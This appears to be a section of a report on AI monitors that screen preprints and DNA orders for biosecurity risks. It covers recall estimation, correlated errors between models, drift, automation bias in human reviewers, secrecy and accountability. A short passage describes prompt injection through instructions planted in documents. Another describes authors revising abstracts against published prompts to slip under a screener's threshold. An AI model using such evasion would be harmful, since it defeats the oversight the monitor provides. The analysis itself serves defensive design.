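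The budget still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the 200th paper has a 2% chance of being concerning, a team that stops there is acting as if a miss were at most about 49 times as bad. Few people would defend that ratio if the miss could contribute to a pandemic. The threshold can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If the number of preprints doubles while the budget stays the same, the 200th paper will have a higher score, and the team will skip some papers that it would have read the year before.

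Medical researchers face a similar choice about when to stop reading papers that software has ranked for a systematic review. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* found no consensus on a stopping rule. Proposals include stopping after a fixed time, after a long run of irrelevant papers, or once a sample suggests that few relevant ones remain. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, developed statistical rules because reviewers otherwise do not know what share of the relevant papers they have seen.

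*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* accepts that money or time may decide when reviewers stop screening, but asks them to state the risk of having missed something. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded papers that no person had read. Of these, 57 did not specify a stopping rule and only seven discussed the possible bias or other limitations. Medical researchers often leave out this information even though they publish their methods, so a confidential security programme would need an explicit requirement to record it.

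### Estimating what the monitor missed

Reviewers can count false alarms as they work through the flags, but they don't see the papers that were missed. The most direct way to look for misses is to have an expert read a random sample of unflagged papers. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a random sample of 100 papers in which 5 are relevant. A collection of 10,000 should then contain about 500 relevant papers, though a sample this small makes the estimate imprecise.

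When concerning papers are very rare, a sample of unflagged papers will usually contain none. In the bioRxiv example, the monitor leaves 26,076 papers unflagged, including 2 that it should have flagged. Auditing 500 of the unflagged papers would take 250 hours, and the chance that they include either missed paper is less than 4%.

An audit that finds no misses still sets an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If a share p of the unflagged papers are concerning, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If n is above 30 and none of the n patients had a complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval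 for the complication rate is 3/n.

Sharma and colleagues drew 500 papers at random from the 50,352 that their word search had removed. If experts read all 500 and found nothing concerning, the true rate under the rule could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%. About 300 concerning papers could therefore remain among those removed. To lower that limit to 20, experts would have to read about 7,500 papers and find none concerning, which would take 3,750 hours at half an hour per paper.

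This is only an illustration, because no expert read the 500 papers. The language model's average score for them was 0.020, but Sharma and colleagues do not say how many reached the threshold. If the average over the 17 criteria includes zeros, the scores add up to about 170 points. The model could then have flagged anywhere from no papers, if every nonzero score was a 1 or 2, to 56 papers, if each of those had one score of 3.

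The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every concerning paper. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a count of zero means little unless we know how thoroughly anyone looked. Human readers overlook things too. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier review of tests in which one person screened the papers. The median share of studies missed was 5%, and the highest was 58%.

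Operators can find more missed threats in the same review hours by auditing mostly papers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also still need to audit some papers with very low scores, since those could contain dangers that the monitor does not recognise at all.

Another method is to plant papers that experts already consider concerning among the incoming ones and count how many the monitor flags. *Evidence of the impacts of pharmaceuticals on aquatic animal behaviour (EIPAAB)* tested its literature search in a similar way, using 83 articles that the search ought to find. The search found 95% of them, though with a sample of that size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 98%.

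Planted items give a direct estimate of recall without requiring anyone to read thousands of harmless papers. But the estimate applies only to papers like the planted ones. Famous cases such as the mousepox study would make the test too easy, because a language model's training data probably includes discussion of the controversy. Writing realistic new examples would avoid this problem but could create an information hazard.

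The last method comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, researchers catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. The equivalent here is to run two independent monitors and have experts check the flags from both. If monitor A finds a concerning papers, monitor B finds b, and m of them appear in both sets, the estimated total is

total = (a × b) ÷ m

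Suppose monitor A finds 15 concerning papers, monitor B finds 12, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total is 18 (15 × 12 ÷ 10). The monitors have found 17 different papers between them, so about one is missing. But if there are another 12 concerning papers whose wording neither monitor can recognise, the calculation will still give 18. The method depends on the two monitors having different blind spots, which is doubtful if both are language models.

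### Several filters, several models

If operators run filters in sequence and every filter has to flag a paper, false alarms fall, but so does recall. Suppose a word search keeps 80% of the concerning papers, a language model flags 90% of those, and a reviewer recognises 95% of those the model flags. The recall of the whole system is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68%. Of 20 concerning papers, about six are lost, four of them at the word search. A developer who tests only the model would correctly report a recall of 90%, even though the system's recall is much lower.

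The alternative is to give every paper to two models and flag it if either one objects. False alarms rise, but a paper escapes only if both models miss it. If each model misses 10% of concerning papers and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

0.10² + correlation × 0.10 × 0.90

| Correlation between the models' misses | Recall when either model can flag |
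|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 99.0% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% |
| 0.7 | 92.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 90.0% |

Several studies suggest that the correlation is high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model answering forecasting questions. Ten copies had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, they were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Asking the same model repeatedly therefore adds very little protection.

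Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. An operator who chooses the two most accurate models available may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

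*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests shared internet training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two models may agree more often than chance simply because some questions are hard, so the measured dependence varies with the baseline researchers choose.

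This objection matters when explaining why models fail together, but much less when using them as monitors. If two models miss the same paper because it is difficult, the paper still goes unflagged. A stronger reason for caution is that none of these studies involved dual-use screening, so it is unknown how correlated the models' errors are there. A different kind of monitor, such as DNA sequence comparison or a question that authors must answer, would probably add more than a second language model.

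Shared errors also make it risky to let one model judge another's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. If a second language model provided the correct answers for testing a dual-use screener, every paper that both models missed would count as a correct decision.

### Drift

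A monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, because the material it scans changes. This is called drift. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which used the frequency of certain internet searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled from laboratory reports and published about two weeks later.

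*The Parable of Google Flu* documents the errors of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season, and Google updated it that year. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. It overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. Its average error was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from the CDC's older data. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information.

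Part of the problem was that Google had originally compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched the flu season by coincidence. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter. The analysis also points to later changes in Google's search engine. In 2011 the company began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes probably led healthy people to make more of the searches that the system counted.

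Similar changes can affect a biosecurity monitor. Scientists adopt new names and methods, companies replace the models that monitors rely on, and AI writing tools alter the style of abstracts. Comparison with the CDC's figures revealed the errors in the flu estimates, but no such record exists for dangerous research, so a monitor could become less accurate for years before anyone noticed.

The number of flags would be a poor warning that recall had fallen. In the bioRxiv example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 44 flags a year. If its recall fell by half, from 90% to 45%, it would still raise about 35, a drop that could be ordinary variation between years. Operators could instead rescore a fixed set of papers every month, which would reveal changes in the model. To detect changes in the literature, they would have to keep adding recent papers that experts had judged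 to the set.

### What an efficiency claim should count

At the earlier estimate of 3.5 cents per abstract, a language model could score the year's 26,357 preprints for about $920. The table adds the work that follows scoring, using the same assumed monitor. It also assumes that reviewers pursue every correct flag and a quarter of the false ones, that each case they pursue takes another four hours, and that each wrongly flagged researcher spends five hours responding.

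| Cost per year | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $920 | $920 |
| First review | 141 hours | 22 hours |
| Follow-up | 336 hours | 100 hours |
| Time of wrongly flagged researchers | 330 hours | 35 hours |
| All human work | 807 hours | 157 hours |

At $100 an hour, the human work in the first column costs about $80,700, nearly 90 times the machine cost. The wrongly flagged researchers do two-fifths of that work, and none of it would appear in the operator's budget. They may also face delays or damage to their reputations, and some may avoid the subject in future. Counting hours also leaves out the harm that would result if others misused the tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research, a risk that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge for their own tools.

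Whether the monitor saves work also depends on what it is compared with. It adds 807 hours of work to the brief checks that bioRxiv volunteers already make, so it should be judged on whether finding up to 18 concerning papers is worth about 45 hours each. A developer could claim that it saves 94% of the work, even after counting everything in the first column, by comparing it with reading all 26,357 preprints at half an hour each. That reading would take about 13,200 hours, and nobody does it now.

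Anyone who claims that a system saves time should also report how much it misses. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* tested four ways of using software to speed up medical reviews. The methods that could save the most time relied on a single human reviewer and, in the worst case, missed more than 40% of the relevant studies.

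## Human review, secrecy and manipulation

Nearly every monitor described so far leaves the final decision to a person. RAND's planned observatory would pass its software's rankings to experts, and staff at DNA companies decide whether to fill a flagged order. Human review makes these systems more reliable only if reviewers catch the software's errors, and nobody appears to have measured how often biosecurity reviewers do. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

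### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

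| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that carried a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to medical practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The task also differs from biosecurity review. A radiologist may look at a mammogram for less than a minute, and a biopsy can later show whether the reading was correct. A biosecurity reviewer may spend perhaps half an hour reading a flagged paper and may never learn whether their judgment was correct.

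A 2025 trial in Pakistan comes closer, because experts there read written cases and a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than the overall gap.

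These physicians had presumably treated patients with similar diseases, whereas a biosecurity reviewer may never have seen a confirmed case of dangerous research, which could make the bias worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check. Judgements about misuse are very hard to check. However, reviewers of papers usually have more time than the physicians, who had about 12 minutes per case.

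Experiments with planted errors may also exaggerate how much people defer to AI in daily work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. The doctors apparently did not copy what the chatbot wrote. But comparing notes might not reveal whether a few doctors had followed an occasional wrong suggestion.

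### What the machine passes over

A reviewer can question a wrong suggestion, but has nothing to question when the system misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same ones with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

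An eye tracker showed that the readers' gaze also settled on these images slightly less often. The study was small, and every reader worked without AI first, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In another eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas that the software had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

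Suppose a machine misses ten dangerous items. At the rates in the British study, people who read everything would find about seven of them without the machine's help and about four with it. In most biosecurity monitors, reviewers would find none, even if they make the final decisions, because they see only what the machine flags.

A ranking can have a similar effect even when the whole list stays visible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports researchers' warning that any risk score or priority signal may influence how people interpret a case. An expert who reviews a biological tool ranked 900th already has a reason to expect to find nothing concerning.

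### Alarm fatigue

Conversely, reviewers may stop taking a monitor's flags seriously if it raises too many false alarms, which is called alarm fatigue. In the earlier bioRxiv example with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises 281 flags a year, of which 18 are correct. A reviewer who closed every flag without reading the paper would be right 94% of the time. This habit would be hard to detect, because a missed paper rarely leads to visible harm.

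The experiments give only indirect evidence about fatigue. The British readers did better with AI even on 14 healthy cases that it had falsely marked, correctly clearing a median of 39% with it and 21% without it. The low suspicion scores beside some markings may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers nevertheless warned that readers may dismiss false prompts. The prompts also added reading time, with a median of 34 seconds for images with four or more markings and 25 seconds for those with none.

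Less experienced people may be more likely to believe a false alarm. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the findings. The percentage did not change for the most experienced readers. A biosecurity team that gives first reviews to junior staff could therefore pass many false alarms on to its experts, and to the researchers who must then answer questions.

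There is better evidence that experts reject good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They could then change each answer after seeing one from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 61 of the 171 decisions where the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, the doctor did not adopt CORA's answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, calls such rejection algorithmic aversion. These doctors had not sat through months of false alarms, which would have made them more sceptical.

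People may pay less attention when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard specialist in visual search quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people miss more as their target becomes less common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a Swedish experiment consistent with this, in which radiologists read a set of old mammograms where half of the women had cancer. They found 81% of the cancers, while the original readers had found 61% in the same images during routine screening. The radiologists in the experiment also wrongly suspected cancer in far more healthy women.

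Planting known cases in a review queue could therefore help keep reviewers alert as well as measure recall, though it might also lead to more false alarms. The planted cases would have to be hard to tell from real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot them and pay less attention to the rest.

### Designs for review

One way to limit automation bias is to make the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed an important cut-off of 25% after seeing the AI's advice. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

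The 7% is low partly because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI advice was right. Answering first evidently does not fully protect people from bad advice. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35%.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians to compare seeing an AI system's opinion before and after making their own judgement. Those who saw the AI opinion first scored 85%, those who judged first scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged first. The researchers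 planted no errors and the AI system alone did at least as well as the clinicians, so the trial gives little evidence of how well clinicians resist bad advice.

The trial also found signs that clinicians influenced the system. When they entered their own answers with the case, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to drift towards those answers, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case first. A biosecurity monitor should therefore score a paper without seeing the reviewer's opinion. Recording both judgements separately would also let the operator count how often the monitor's score changes a reviewer's judgement and how often the change is for the better.

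Having two reviewers is another common safeguard, but they are not fully independent if both see the same score. The Swedish radiologists worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements, but with AI support they found 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They also correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. Part of the change may be because the software was set for routine screening, where cancer is rare. Hiding the score from at least one reviewer would preserve more independence. A second reviewer would also double the time for first reviews, from 141 to 282 hours a year in the bioRxiv example.

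Warnings from other models cost less than a second human reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped. In dual-use screening, the warning models might also make the same mistake as the main model, and the reviewer would see a green rating beside a wrong answer.

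Chanda and colleagues found that requiring an AI to quote its evidence can help or hurt. In their study, doctors judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer.

| The doctor's view of the sources | Switched to CORA's answer when CORA was right and the doctor was wrong | Kept their own answer when CORA was wrong and the doctor was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
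| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Evidence that seemed to support CORA helped doctors correct their own errors, but it also led most of them to abandon a right answer when CORA was wrong. The counts in the last column are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from trickier questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

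A quotation is still better than a score alone, because a reviewer can check it. Sharma and colleagues prompt the model for one or two lines of evidence with each score, but they allow it to give an inference instead of a quotation. Under a stricter rule, the model would have to quote an exact passage, and the reviewer would have to read the text around it. Even then, quotations would only help reviewers check papers the model had flagged, because no passage can prove that a paper contains nothing dangerous.

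The remaining design addresses that problem by letting the software flag work for review but not clear it. None of these experiments tested this rule. The case for it rests on results like the British one, in which people missed what the software had missed. A committee that already reads every proposal could adopt the rule with little extra work, using the software only to point out things members might miss. At bioRxiv, a strict version would require a person to clear all 26,357 preprints, which would take about 13,200 hours of reading a year. A weaker version would be feasible. If an editor, an author's declaration or a tip from a colleague raised a concern, a low score from the software would not be enough to dismiss it.

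### Secret lists and outside checks

A list that ranks papers or tools by danger helps reviewers decide where to look first, but it would also help an attacker find the most dangerous ones. It can therefore be an information hazard even if every item on it is already public. However, keeping the list secret prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes.

The Global Risk Index does not name the tools it assessed, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a deliberate precaution. There is a good case for this, because most of the tools with the highest rating are open source, and naming them would direct an attacker to freely downloadable software that nobody can recall.

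Secrecy also makes the index harder for other researchers to use and check. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out how American and British rules cover such tools, but without the names they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. They traced 103 of 361 protein models to a country and worked with 42 from the United States and 11 from the United Kingdom. They acknowledge that their list differs from the index's. Outsiders also cannot check whether the index's ratings are right, or whether other weights would have changed them. Manlangit and colleagues withheld some of their own data for the same reason the index withheld names, so later researchers will have the same difficulty with their work.

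RAND plans to provide summaries from the observatory to the public and detailed assessments to trusted government users. Governments could then act on a rating without publishing a guide for attackers. But officials who can read an assessment may not be able to test it. That would take biologists who rate the same tool without knowing the first result. In its description of the observatory, RAND doesn't mention giving independent scientists or the tools' developers access to the detailed assessments.

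Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, say they are releasing their prompts, rubrics and annotated data so that others can verify and improve the work. The prompts have already helped readers do this by revealing, for example, that one of them counts a comparison of flu strains as a sign of enhancement, which nobody could have inferred from the scores alone. The screened papers were already public, and the screener read only their titles and abstracts.

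The annotated data could still save an attacker some searching. But hiding them while publishing the prompts would offer little protection, because anyone could score the same 1,000 abstracts again for about $35, at the earlier estimate of 3.5 cents each. The index's ratings would be much harder to reproduce because they depend on specialists' judgement, so secrecy offers more protection for the index than for the screener.

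Outsiders can check a hidden list to some extent. The operator could ask a few vetted experts to rate a random sample in confidence, then publish how often their ratings matched the original ones. Readers would have to trust the experts but would not need to see the list. Biosecurity researchers already publish results while holding back dangerous details. Liu and colleagues, for example, reported scores for evading DNA screening but withheld the prompt.

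### Writing for an automated reader

Some people will change what they write if they know that software will scan it, and most of them won't be attackers. A virologist who fears that a flag will delay a paper may describe the work in blander terms or move a detail from the abstract to a supplement. The developer of a biological tool may stress its medical uses and omit the others. A developer could also keep changing the answers in RAND's planned risk calculator until the estimate fell, although the result will not count as a safety certificate.

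Someone can also try to deceive a language model by putting instructions to it in a document. The model may follow them as if they came from the operator, which a person would not do. Operators can reduce this risk by separating their own instructions from the text under review and by looking for hidden text, but neither measure is completely reliable.

Sharma and colleagues plan to replace their word search with software that compares meanings, which should catch synonyms and paraphrases but cannot catch what an author has left out. Publishing the prompts also makes evasion easier, because authors can score their own abstracts and revise them until they fall below the threshold. Keeping the prompts secret would slow authors down, though they could still guess roughly what a dual-use screener looks for.

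Random audits are a good defence because changing the wording does not change the odds. If the operator selects papers by lot and an expert reads each one in full, a bland abstract is as likely to come up as an alarming one. Auditing 2% of the preprints that the example monitor leaves unflagged would mean reading about 520 papers a year, or 260 hours at half an hour each. A laboratory that disguised one paper would have only a 2% chance of selection. If it disguised ten, the chance that at least one would come up is

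1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Higher audit rates are practical where there are fewer documents. The 2026 policy allows the US review body to audit up to 25% of the statements that rule out dangerous gain-of-function research. If it audited 25%, chosen at random, someone who filed three false statements would have a 58% chance of facing at least one audit.

Auditors should also compare the machine's score for the abstract with their own judgement of the full paper. One large gap may be innocent, since abstracts are short. Repeated gaps from the same laboratory, or a sudden rise in gaps after the operator publishes its prompts, would suggest that people have learned to write abstracts that avoid detection.

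### Who answers for mistakes

When a monitor misses a dangerous paper, everyone involved can blame someone else. The reviewer never saw the paper, the operator used a respected model, and the company that built the model never promised it could do this job. The person who makes the final decision is formally responsible. Making reviewers feel that responsibility may help, because people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to Dratsch in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an article from the radiology society RSNA.

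A reviewer can reasonably be held responsible only for the papers the system showed them. If the keyword search dropped a paper, whoever chose the keywords is responsible. If the paper scored just below the threshold, whoever set the threshold, or the review budget behind it, is responsible. To trace this later, the operator would have to record the model version, prompt, score and threshold for every item, and who closed each flag and why.

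Such records could give operators a reason to flag fewer papers. After a disaster, a flag that someone closed looks worse than a paper that was never flagged, so an operator worried about blame might raise the threshold for flagging. Holding operators responsible for low recall found in their audits, as well as for mishandled flags, would weaken this incentive.

At present, biosecurity oversight relies mostly on scientists to declare the risks of their own work. Sharma and colleagues describe a reporting framework that journals tested between 2017 and 2019. The journals asked authors to describe any dual-use oversight in a free-text box and relied entirely on what they wrote. An AI monitor would add a second source of information, but it would also expose scientists to automated accusations.

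Sharma and colleagues emphasise that a flag does not mean an author was negligent. They promise transparent methods and a role for several groups in governing the tools, but they describe no procedure for authors to dispute a flag. RAND's account of the observatory does not mention one for developers either. Sharma and colleagues also say they study publications and do not track individual scientists, but their data include authors' names, so anyone with the scores and names could sort the flags by person.

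A flagged researcher needs to know which passage and which criterion led to the flag in order to respond. The researchers behind the flu comparison could then explain that they had only compared existing strains, if that was true. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide the appeal, because people tend to defend their earlier judgements. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should correct its own record and notify everyone who received the flag.

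Although telling the author of a public preprint about a flag reveals little, telling a suspected attacker could ruin an investigation. In that case, an independent reviewer with access to the evidence could represent the person's interests until it is safe to notify them. DNA customers may need this protection most if suppliers share warnings, because a customer who convinced one supplier that a warning was mistaken would still be flagged by the others.
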